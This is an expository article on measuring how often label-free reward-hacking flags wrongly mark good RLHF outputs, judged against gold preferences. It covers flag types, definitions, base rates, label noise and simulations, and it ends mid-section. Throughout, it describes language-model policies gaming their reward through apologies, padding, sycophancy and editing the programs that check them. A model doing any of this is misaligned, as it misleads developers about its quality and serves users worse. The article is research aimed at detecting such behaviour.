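# Measuring False Positives of Label-Free Exploit Flags against Gold Preferences

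## Reward models, exploit flags and gold preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People cannot grade every answer the model produces during training, so developers collect a limited set of human judgements, fit a second model to predict them, and use its predictions as grades. The second model is the proxy reward model, or proxy, and the language model in training is the policy. The proxy makes errors, and an output that gets a high proxy reward because of an error rather than its quality is an exploit. Researchers call the drift of training towards exploits reward hacking or reward overoptimisation.

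A label-free exploit flag is a rule that marks outputs as likely exploits without new human labels. It is appealing because new human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. However, the rule can also flag good answers. Measuring how often this happens requires gold preferences, which are trusted judgements of quality that the flag's designers were trying to do without.

### The three steps of RLHF

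The usual reference for the method is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write demonstrations of good answers and developers train a pretrained model to imitate them. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this step. The result is the SFT model. Its answer to a given prompt is the baseline output, against which any later improvement is measured.

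Reward modelling comes next. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the developers fitted the proxy to the pairwise comparisons that these rankings contain. The link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model. As the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item $i$ has a hidden positive strength $p_i$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ gives a score $r_i$ that can take any value, and the probability then depends only on the difference between two scores:

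$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred output and $y_l$ the rejected one. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the proxy's parameters $\theta$ to minimise the Bradley–Terry loss, which is small when the proxy scores the preferred output well above the rejected one:

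$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves this loss unchanged. A proxy reward of 4 therefore means little unless it is compared with the baseline output's reward for the same prompt.

In the third step the policy starts as a copy of the SFT model and generates answers to new prompts. The proxy scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, commonly Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), makes outputs more probable when they score above expectation and less probable when they score below it. The objective is

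$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\phi}\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)} \right]$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the policy. On average the second term equals $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from the SFT model's. This KL penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the proxy has some claim to accuracy.

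### Why training finds the proxy's errors

Reward models predict human preferences imperfectly even before any optimisation. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of labelers from their own training groups 72.4% of the time, and of labelers from a held-out group 69.6% of the time. The training labelers agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, so the models did roughly as well as another person would have. But average accuracy is no longer the right measure once an optimiser searches for high scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment distinct from the book with the same main title, explains that the relevant measure is the loss of true utility at the output the optimiser selects, which can be large even when the reward model's average error is small.

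*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows the mechanism with a small example. A model can give three answers to a prompt, with starting probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2% and true acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature, which is strong enough to give the rare third answer the highest reward. The proxy ranks the two common answers correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test on the model's usual outputs would find few errors.

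The KL penalty slows the policy's shift toward outputs that the proxy overrates, but does not prevent it. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) gives the known solution of the penalised objective, in which the best policy multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. In the three-answer example, the worst answer becomes as likely as the best once its proxy reward exceeds the best answer's by $\beta \ln(0.49/0.02)$, or about $3.2\beta$, so a small error in the proxy is enough when $\beta$ is small.

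More preference data of the same kind would not necessarily help. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the problem as distribution shift. Developers fit the proxy to pairs of outputs from the SFT model, but during reinforcement learning it scores outputs from a policy that keeps moving away from that model. If no setting of the proxy's parameters reproduces human preference exactly, the best fit on the SFT model's outputs is generally not the best fit on the policy's outputs, however many comparisons of SFT outputs the developers collect.

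The reward model errors that policies exploit during training are often mundane. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies; the policy apologised persistently until the training run collapsed. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark assembled from eleven datasets, has a category for this kind of exploit called "output style gaming", which covers length, formatting and keyword density.

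Features like these also occur in good answers, and the overlap seems to affect which errors a policy exploits first. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a scorer (a prompted language model rather than a trained reward model) and tracked a clean score alongside it. On an instruction-following dataset, exploitation began at about step 116 for a bonus on certain words, at step 301 for a bonus on a particular layout, and at step 478 for a bonus on self-praise. Early in training, the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer, relative to an unsuccessful one, were 1.09, 0.86 and 0.53 respectively. The pattern is only suggestive because there was one run per bias. If it holds, detection is harder because the features that become exploits first are also the least reliable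 evidence of an exploit.

### What a flag takes in and gives out

Suppose a user asks how to undo the last commit (the last saved set of changes) in Git, a program for tracking versions of code. The SFT model replies with a one-line command that removes the commit and deletes the changes in it. Later in training, the policy produces two much longer answers, and the proxy scores both far above this baseline reply.

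The first answer restates the question, says that version control is important in development, lists "key considerations" under bold headings, recommends care, and offers further help. It contains no command. The second answer gives one command for keeping the work, another for deleting it, and a third for when colleagues already have the commit, and it explains briefly why the first two commands would cause trouble in that case. It is longer because the correct answer depends on facts that the user left out. A flag that marks both answers correctly catches an exploit in the first, but its mark on the second is a false positive because the added length is an improvement.

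An exploit flag takes the prompt, the output and usually the output's proxy reward. Some methods also use the baseline output, scores from other reward models, or activations from the proxy or the policy. The flag produces a suspicion score, which developers can threshold to get a yes or no, or use directly as a penalty in training. "Label-free" means only that the flag needs no new labels, since nearly every flag relies on the old preference data used to train the proxy.

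The proxy reward cannot serve as the exploit flag. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) plotted responses with proxy rewards above 0.85. On a sycophancy task, where the exploit is agreeing with a mistaken user, 32 were genuine and 74 were exploits. On a coding task, 2 were genuine and 303 were exploits. If all these responses had been flagged, 30% of the flags on the sycophancy task and fewer than 1% on the coding task would have been false positives.

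Flags based on ensemble disagreement score each answer with several reward models and treat a wide spread of scores as a warning. Hahami and colleagues review the common ways of turning the spread into a lower reward: take the minimum score, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. If the models share a failure, they can all give an exploit similar scores. Their scores can also differ widely on a good answer merely because nothing like it was in their training data.

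Another signal comes from the reward model's latent space, the internal numerical representation from which it computes a score. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) maps where the SFT model's outputs fall in that space and flags outputs of the trained policy that lie improbably far from them. The three-command Git answer is unlike anything the SFT model wrote, so whether this rule flags it depends on whether the latent space separates unusual answers that are better from unusual answers that are worse.

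Other flags are computed from the policy's own activations. The best-known quantity is energy loss, which *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines as the drop in the total size of the activations across a layer. The paper reports that energy loss in the final layer rises throughout training and rises excessively on exploits.

Sensitivity tests change something that shouldn't matter and check whether the result changes too. A developer might strip the headings and bullet points from an answer and score it again. A large drop in the score suggests that the reward came from the layout. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) applies the idea to logic puzzles by rewriting each puzzle in an equivalent form, where a real solution still works but a shortcut may fail. This test needs only the model's outputs. A sensitivity test gives a false alarm when the change does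 matter, as when it removes the headings in the Git answer that tell the reader which command fits which case.

Length rules are the simplest option. They flag or penalise outputs that exceed the baseline length by some margin, so they would treat the two Git answers identically. Beigi and colleagues' summarisation runs show why this is a practical worry. Ordinary PPO raised one model's average summary length from 142 to 341 tokens (word fragments), while a crude measure of overlap with reference summaries rose slightly, from 22.8 to 24.1. Much of the added length was surely padding, but the summaries had not become worse overall by that measure.

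Finally, a developer can prompt a language model to judge whether a text looks like an exploit. Beigi and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 on 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with high proxy rewards. The average score for being genuine was 0.78 for the genuine responses and 0.34 for the exploits. This separation is useful, but GPT-4 could still misjudge many individual responses. Validating GPT-4 as a flag is also difficult because it has served as the reference standard elsewhere. Miao and colleagues used its verdicts to decide which responses counted as exploits in the energy-loss experiments.

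### The cost of a wrong flag

The effect of a wrong flag depends on how the training run uses it. If developers drop flagged outputs from the batch, the policy learns nothing from the three-command answer. A penalty does more damage because PPO compares each reward with the expected reward for that prompt. If an improved answer's penalised reward falls below that expectation, training makes the answer less likely. Some developers may also stop a run when the share of flagged outputs rises, a use that Miao and colleagues propose for their latent-space measure. Enough wrong flags would then end a run that was still improving.

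Beigi and colleagues' method allows a rough calculation. Their detector, the Auditor, estimates the probability that a response is genuine, and training multiplies the proxy reward by that probability raised to a power, 2 for the sycophancy and length tasks. A good but unusual answer with an estimate of 0.3 keeps 9% of its reward. On average the method did far better than that: genuine responses kept about four-fifths of their reward and exploits 5 to 7%. Raising the power further continued to reduce exploitation but began to suppress genuine behaviour as well. (The Auditor is not purely label-free, since Beigi and colleagues checked its examples of good responses against ground-truth metrics.)

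To count false positives, a study compares its flags with reference labels that mark each response as an exploit or not, but these labels can also be wrong. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) describes a detector trained on labelled text. Fixed rules classed 14 flagged responses as non-hacking, which made them false positives. A language-model judge then found exploit-related reasoning in ten of the 14, so the detector made 14 mistakes according to the rules but perhaps only four according to the judge.

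Researchers have validated flags against five kinds of standard. In a simulation, a second and usually larger reward model, called the gold reward model, can stand in for human preference and give every output a "true" score at almost no cost. Simulated annotators, which are language models prompted to choose between outputs as a person would, supply preference labels instead of scores. An AI judge can label an output as an exploit directly, as GPT-4 did in the energy-loss work. Human annotators come closest to the preferences RLHF is supposed to serve, but they are the most expensive, so studies tend to use them on small samples. Coding tasks allow a partly automatic check, because a program that games the visible tests will often fail hidden ones. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of this type, combines hidden tests with language-model judges and a manual review of the flagged cases.

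## What counts as a false positive and how the error rates are computed

A gold preference ranks one output above another. Scoring a flag requires converting these rankings into exploit or non-exploit labels. Published definitions of reward hacking imply different ways to do this, so the same flag on the same output can be correct under one definition and a false positive under another. The error rates computed from the labels are simple fractions, but they measure different things, and one depends heavily on how common exploits are.

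### Three definitions of a real improvement

The most lenient definition, the baseline rule, treats an output as a real improvement if its gold score is higher than the baseline output's, so a flag on it is a false positive. The rule adapts a definition from *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024). *Correlated Proxies* defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward on average than a base policy, such as the SFT model. It argues that a definition needs a threshold because outputs that are mediocre but not bad don't obviously count as hacking. The base policy is a natural choice, since a developer whose trained policy earns less true reward would have done better to keep the base policy.

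In their RLHF experiment, a larger reward model supplied the true reward. The base policy scored 16.37. Training without a KL penalty for moving away from the base policy lowered the score to 9.16, while training with a well-tuned penalty raised it to 16.81. Only the unpenalised policy was reward hacking by their definition. But these scores are averages and a flag marks individual answers, so the KL-penalised policy may well have done worse than the base policy on many prompts.

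The checkpoint rule compares the output with that of an earlier version of the policy. It draws on *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, in which Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. In one of their examples, the owner of a cleaning robot values three rooms equally but rewards the robot only for the attic. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, the proxy reward rises from 0 to 1 and the true reward falls from 2 to 1.

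This definition doesn't include a base policy, so a decline from a good checkpoint counts even if the policy is still better than the SFT model. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) therefore describes Laidlaw and colleagues' definition as the less strict of the two. Skalse and colleagues describe a typical training run, in which true reward rises and then falls while proxy reward keeps rising. The difference between the definitions matters most just after the peak in true reward, when many outputs still count as improvements under the baseline rule but already count as exploits under the checkpoint rule. A practical weakness of the checkpoint rule is that its results depend on which checkpoint the developer compares against.

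The gap rule classifies an output by whether the proxy overstates its quality. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) defines reward hacking as taking an action whose proxy reward is far above its true reward, and calls the difference the reward gap. In RLHF, only differences between scores have meaning, so the natural version of the rule compares gains over the baseline output. An output is an exploit if its proxy gain is larger than its gold gain, and a real improvement otherwise.

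The gap rule requires both gains to be in common units, because subtracting the baseline removes the arbitrary constant in each score but not a difference in scale. A study can, for example, divide each gain by its standard deviation over SFT outputs. The rule also needs a margin, because even if the proxy's errors were pure symmetric noise and the policy exploited nothing, about half of all outputs would have a proxy gain above their gold gain. The share would be higher among outputs selected for high proxy reward.

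Now take an output with a proxy gain of 3.0 and a gold gain of 0.5, both on the Bradley–Terry scale. The proxy predicts that a judge would prefer it to the baseline output about 95% of the time, while the gold score implies about 62%. In the earlier Git example, this could be an answer that gives the right command and surrounds it with headings and reassurance that the proxy overrates. Suppose a flag marks it:

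- Under the gap rule the flag is correct, because the proxy overstates the gain by 2.5.
- Under the baseline rule the flag is a false positive, because the answer is better than the baseline.
- Under the checkpoint rule the verdict depends on the earlier answer. If that answer had a gold gain of 0.9, the new one is a decline and the flag is correct. If it had a gold gain of 0.2, the flag is a false positive.

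The right rule depends on what the developer does with the flag. If the developer drops flagged outputs from training, the baseline rule is useful because it counts the flagged outputs that are improvements, which the policy loses. If the flag only lowers the reward, the gap rule seems more appropriate, because this output's reward was too high and any deduction up to 2.5 brings it closer to its true value. A study that uses the gap rule will tend to report fewer false positives for the same flag than one that uses the baseline rule.

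Studies can skip the baseline when answers are simply right or wrong. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) give a model an arithmetic puzzle and let it edit the program that checks its solution. They count a response as reward hacking if it passes the check without solving the puzzle. A strict baseline rule would be misleading here because a correct solution to a puzzle that the SFT model already solved is not an exploit, even though it is no improvement on the baseline.

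### The reward model's own false positives

"False positive" also has an older, nearly opposite meaning in this literature. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses it for behaviour that a reward model wrongly scores highly, and equates it with reward hacking. To find such cases, the paper's method generates behaviour that maximises the predicted reward and asks a person to label it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of automatic graders in reinforcement learning, uses the term the same way. One of its examples is a language-model judge that approves a response consisting of a single colon.

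The colon is a bad output that the judge scored as good, so it is a false positive of the judge. An exploit flag that marks the colon is correct, which makes it a true positive of the flag. A false positive of the flag is a good output that it marks as bad, such as the three-command Git answer. A high "false positive rate" in a paper may therefore mean that the judge accepts too many bad outputs or that the flag marks too many good ones, and these problems call for opposite remedies.

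The denominators differ too. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a study of faulty graders, computes the grader's false positive rate by dividing accepted incorrect outputs by all incorrect outputs. It also reports an exploit rate, the share of all sampled outputs that are rewarded but incorrect, which corresponds to prevalence in an evaluation of flags. If a policy gets 40% of its problems wrong and the grader accepts 5% of wrong answers, the exploit rate is 2%. This rate rises if the policy learns to produce the wrong answers that the grader accepts.

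### From recall and prevalence to the share of wrong flags

With reference labels in place, every output falls into one of four groups. Write $TP$ for flagged exploits, $FP$ for flagged non-exploits, $FN$ for exploits the flag missed and $TN$ for non-exploits it left alone. With $N$ outputs in total, the four rates are

$$\text{recall } R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{false positive rate } F = \frac{FP}{FP+TN},$$

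$$\text{prevalence } \pi = \frac{TP+FN}{N}, \qquad \text{false discovery proportion } D = \frac{FP}{FP+TP}.$$

The false positive rate and the false discovery proportion have the same numerator, the number of good outputs that were flagged, so they are easy to confuse. The false positive rate divides this count by the number of good outputs, while the false discovery proportion divides it by the number of flagged outputs. Precision is one minus the false discovery proportion.

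The other three rates determine the false discovery proportion. Exploits make up a share $\pi$ of all outputs and the flag marks a fraction $R$ of them, so correct flags are a share $\pi R$ of all outputs. Non-exploits make up $1-\pi$ and the flag marks a fraction $F$ of them, so wrong flags are a share $(1-\pi)F$. Dividing wrong flags by all flags gives

$$D = \frac{(1-\pi)F}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

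Suppose a flag has a recall of 79% and a false positive rate of 6%, similar to what *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) reports for its detector. The table shows how the flag would perform on 1,000 outputs at three levels of prevalence.

| Prevalence | Exploits | Exploits flagged | Non-exploits flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
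| 2% | 20 | 16 | 59 | 79% |
| 17% | 170 | 134 | 50 | 27% |
| 60% | 600 | 474 | 24 | 5% |

The flag distinguishes exploits from non-exploits equally well in all three rows. At 2% prevalence there are 49 non-exploits for every exploit, so even a false positive rate of about 6% produces more wrong flags than correct ones. To bring the share of wrong flags back to 27% at that prevalence, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.6%.

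People who run detectors in other fields call this the base-rate problem. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of tools that look for fabricated citations, the best independent tool has a precision of about 16% when 2% of citations are fabricated. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images when 1% of images are AI-generated. One detector has a precision of 57%, while an ensemble with a false positive rate 9.4 times as high has a precision of 13%.

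Prevalence does not change which of two flags is more precise on the same outputs. The number of wrong flags per correct flag is $\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{F}{R}$, and only the ratio $F/R$ depends on the flag. *HALLMARK* varied the prevalence from 1% to 5% and found the ranking of tools essentially unchanged. A validation study on an artificial mix of outputs can therefore still show which flag is more precise, even though the precision it measures won't carry over to training.

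Precision on a balanced test set overstates precision at a lower prevalence. The test set that Beigi and colleagues built for their Auditor, for example, has a prevalence of 50% by construction. When the flag in the table fires on such a set, it would be wrong about 7% of the time, compared with 79% at a prevalence of 2%. It is better to report recall and the false positive rate, then calculate precision at a stated, realistic prevalence. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict unethical actions by language models, calculates precision at a prevalence of 8%, though that figure is the rate of malicious user queries and only a stand-in for the rate of model misbehaviour. It calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of cases and has a precision of at least 70%. To qualify, a monitor that misses exactly 25% can flag at most about 2.8% of harmless cases.

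### When exploits go from rare to common

Prevalence can move through most of its range within a single training run. *SimHack* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning on coding tasks, found that sampling more answers per prompt can make hacking start earlier. According to the paper, hacking is rare at first, so more samples raise the chance that the policy finds a hack and training reinforces it. Khalifa and colleagues measured the rise in models that they first fine-tuned on demonstrations, about 1.2% of which contained a hack, and then trained with reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B began with hacking rates near zero, peaked at 80–90% during training and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero throughout.

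If the flag in the table kept its recall and false positive rate over such a run, about four in five flags would be wrong at a prevalence of 2%, and about one in a hundred at 85%. Pooling the whole run would give a single precision dominated by the late phase, when exploits are common. Most warnings would be false in the early phase, when a warning would be most useful. For a policy that never learns to hack, as with Llama 3.1 8B, nearly every flag would be wrong throughout the run.

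The flag can still be useful early on. At 2% prevalence, dropping all flagged outputs removes 16 of the 20 exploits, along with 59 of the 980 non-exploits. A developer who can easily sample more answers may accept that loss. The flag is much less useful if a person has to review each flagged output, because 59 of the 75 reviews find nothing wrong. The false discovery proportion is therefore the more relevant figure for review, while the false positive rate is the better guide to how much good training data a filter discards.

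If a rule stops the run when the share of flagged outputs rises, a batch of 1,000 outputs is barely large enough to detect exploits at a prevalence of 2%. The flag marks about 60 of the 1,000 outputs when there are no exploits and about 75 when the prevalence is 2%, but the first number varies by around 7 or 8 between samples by chance alone.

The harm that false positives do in training also depends on which answers they fall on. A flag that cancels a good answer's reward is in effect a reward error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Python problems and inverted answers' test results at random 10% of the time. The best validation reward fell only from 0.900 to 0.864. But Gupta and Joshi, reviewing 58 studies, conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate, because random errors mostly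 slow learning while errors linked to a property of the response can do lasting damage. A flag's false positives are probably of the second kind, since they tend to fall on answers that are long or unlike anything the SFT model wrote. An overall false positive rate of 6% could mean 2% on ordinary answers and 40% on the unusual good ones from which the policy can learn the most.

Recall and the false positive rate may also change as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model and only 17% from a stronger one. Exploit flags may not deteriorate in the same way, but a rate measured on early outputs is weak evidence of the rate on later ones. Comparisons between runs have the same problem. Plesner and colleagues point out that they measured the accuracy of each of two model-based graders on outputs from its own policy, so the figures don't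 compare the graders on the same outputs.

### High precision with a high false positive rate

The error rates can mislead in the other direction when nearly everything is an exploit. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, studied a method that raises a model's reward by rewriting its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives) instead of changing its weights. A monitor, which is another language model, flags each rewritten prompt that describes a reward hack. The flags apply to prompts rather than outputs, and each prompt's reference label is how often the model hacks when it follows that prompt.

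In the Hinted MMLU setting, the model answers multiple-choice questions. Half of them contain a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and on those questions the reward goes to the hinted answer. The monitor had a precision of 0.85, meaning that 85% of its flags were correct, but its false positive rate was 0.54 because it flagged 30 of the 56 prompts that rarely caused hacking.

Part of the contrast comes from different cut-offs. For the precision of 0.85, a flag was correct if the prompt caused hacking at least 40% of the time, while the false positive rate covers prompts that caused it at most 20% of the time. Biddulph and Carroll also report precision with a 20% cut-off, so that both measures use the same threshold. The table uses that cut-off and adds their other two settings, Targeted Sycophancy, where the hack is to agree with trusting users' delusions, and Word Chain, where it is to leave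 out self-criticism that the user asked for.

| Setting | Prompts flagged | Flags that were wrong | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | 603 of 632 | 5% | 54% (30 of 56) |
| Targeted Sycophancy | 36 of 86 | 6% | 4% (2 of 47) |
| Word Chain | 31 of 99 | 6% | 5% (2 of 39) |

The share of wrong flags was almost the same in all three settings, but the false positive rate shows that the monitor hardly separated harmless prompts from harmful ones in Hinted MMLU. It flagged 95% of all prompts in that setting. About 91% of all prompts there caused hacking, so a monitor that flagged every prompt would have been right 91% of the time. Precision is hard to interpret without comparing it to this baseline.

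Most of the false positives in Hinted MMLU came from prompts that told the model to repeat an answer it had supposedly given before, an instruction the model did not reliably follow. The monitor flagged the hack described in the prompt, while the behavioural reference label recorded that little hacking took place, and both were correct. They disagree because they define an exploit differently, much as the baseline rule and the gap rule do.

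### Errors in the reference labels

The calculations so far assume that the reference labels are correct. Suppose instead that each label has a 25% chance of being wrong, independently of everything else, and that the true false discovery proportion is 10%. Among 100 flagged outputs, 10 are non-exploits and 90 are exploits. On average, 7.5 of the non-exploits are labeled correctly and 22.5 of the exploits are mislabeled as non-exploits, so the measured false discovery proportion is 30%, three times the true figure.

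Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out the general relation for language-model judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect. Applied to flags, let $D$ be the true false discovery proportion, $q_1$ the probability that the labels recognise a non-exploit and $q_0$ the probability that they recognise an exploit. The expected measured value is

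$$D_{\text{measured}} = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,D + (1 - q_0).$$

With $q_0 = q_1 = 0.75$ this is $0.5D + 0.25$, so a true value of 10% would appear as 30%. Symmetric errors pull every result towards 50%, which makes a good flag look worse and a very bad one look better. For example, a true value of 79% would appear as about 64%.

Label error also distorts the other rates, and it can distort recall more. In the earlier example with 170 exploits among 1,000 outputs, if 25% of labels are wrong, 335 outputs are labeled as exploits, most of them wrongly. The flag marks about 113 of the 335, so its measured recall is 34% instead of the true 79%. The measured false positive rate rises from 6% to about 11%.

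If a study knows how accurate its labels are, it can reverse the distortion with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that Lee and colleagues recommend:

$$\hat{D} = \frac{D_{\text{measured}} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

In the example, this gives $(0.30 - 0.25)/0.5 = 0.10$, the true value. However, dividing by 0.5 doubles the sampling error. With 100 flagged outputs, the 95% margin around the corrected 10% is about 18 percentage points, so the data would be compatible with any false positive rate from zero to about 28%. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable as the denominator approaches zero, which happens when the labels are little better than chance. The study also has to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from a sample with trusted human labels, which adds uncertainty.

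The InstructGPT labelers give a rough idea of whether a 25% error rate is realistic. They agreed on about 73% of comparisons, which is how often two judges would agree if each erred independently 16% of the time. Some of the disagreement must have been difference of taste rather than error, but label noise of this order seems to be common even among trained people.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. If the labels come from a judge that is biased against long answers, as the flag is, the judge will tend to confirm the flag's mistakes. Suppose 27% of flagged outputs are non-exploits, and the judge labels four-fifths of those as exploits but mislabels only 5% of the true exploits. The measured false discovery proportion is then 9%, a third of the true value. Label error makes the flag look better than it is in this case, whereas independent error made it look worse. Adding more judges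 may not help much, since Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judge models carry about as much information as two independent votes.

The correction formula still works in this case, but only with values of $q_0$ and $q_1$ that hold for flagged outputs. A judge that is right 90% of the time on ordinary answers may be right far less often on the long, unusual ones the flag selects, so a study needs trusted human labels on a sample of the flagged outputs.

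## Validation with a second reward model as the standard

In a simulation, the gold reward model replaces people. It supplies the preferences for training the proxy and later scores the policy's outputs. Quality is defined as the gold score, so researchers can label any output immediately. This design could measure a flag's false positives very precisely, but the published studies have mostly used it to measure something else.

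### The original design

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) built this design at OpenAI for *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which studies how far a policy can safely optimise a proxy. Their gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and most of the policies had 1.2 billion. For training data, a policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the researchers always labelled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing.

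They then optimised against each proxy in two ways. For reinforcement learning they used PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. In best-of-n sampling the policy's weights stay fixed: the policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt, and the one with the highest proxy reward becomes the output. For both methods they tracked the average gold score as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and set the initial policy's average to 0. The gold score rose and then fell, and two formulas fitted the curves well:

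$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how fast further optimisation erodes it. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, before running the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the later results.

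According to the formulas, the best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement-learning curve does so at about 2.7 times its peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. Between the peak and the return to the starting level, the baseline rule and a checkpoint rule set at the peak classify the average answer in opposite ways, so anyone reporting a simulation has to state which rule they used.

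Part of the shortfall between proxy and gold scores needs no exploit. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold score $G$ plus independent noise $Z$. Choosing answers with high proxy rewards then also means choosing answers with lucky noise. If both parts follow normal distributions centred on zero, the expected gold score of an answer with proxy reward $p$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid p] = p \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

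If the noise has a third of the gold score's variance, a proxy gain of 2 predicts a gold gain of 1.5. A study that uses the gap rule could set its margin to this expected shortfall of 0.5, and count an output as an exploit only if its gold gain is clearly below 1.5. In this model a higher proxy reward always predicts a higher gold score, so noise alone cannot produce the later decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the proxy's failures on outputs unlike its training data.

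### Later simulations with label noise

Human annotators often disagree on a quarter of comparisons or more, but the labels in the original design contained no disagreement. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2023) therefore flipped 25% of the labels at random, and 35% in an additional test. Its gold model was a public reward model from AlpacaFarm, a dataset and toolkit for simulating RLHF. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang et al., 2024) used a similar simulation to test its own reward model, which was designed to discard information irrelevant to preference.

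| Simulation | Gold model | Proxies | Policy | Training labels flipped | Form of the gold results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6B | 3M to 3B | 1.2B, 6B | None | Curves, plus sample answers to one question |
| Coste and colleagues | 7B | 7M, 44M, 1.3B | 1.4B | None, 25%, 35% | Curves, final scores, win rates |
| Miao and colleagues | 7B | 70M, 410M, 1.4B | 1.4B | None, 25% | Curves, final scores |

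Both later studies add noise only to the labels that train the proxy, not to the gold scores used for evaluation. This noise makes the proxy worse. A proxy that ranked answers exactly as the gold model does would match only 75% of the noisy labels, and a proxy trained on limited data will learn some of the flipped labels as if they were real preferences. The 25% is not the error rate of the reference labels, so correcting for it with the Rogan–Gladen formula would be a mistake.

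Adding label noise gives a flag more exploits to detect. Coste and colleagues found overoptimisation difficult to observe in best-of-n sampling without label noise, and used the noise to highlight it. Miao and colleagues saw an ordinary proxy become much less stable once they added noise. The experimenter's choice of noise level therefore partly determines how common exploits are in these simulations, and also what share of flags would be wrong.

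Label noise also changes the signal a flag is based on. Coste and colleagues found that the variance of scores across several proxies started much higher with noisy labels than with clean ones, before the policy had learned to exploit anything. A threshold chosen in the clean condition would therefore probably flag many ordinary answers in the noisy one. Random flips also understate the problem of human error, because they favour no particular kind of answer, whereas annotators who like long or confident answers push every proxy in the same direction.

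### Scoring flags one output at a time

Ensemble variance is a convenient flag to test, because Coste and colleagues already compute it. They train five proxies on identical data with different random seeds, then lower the reward of an answer when the proxies disagree about it:

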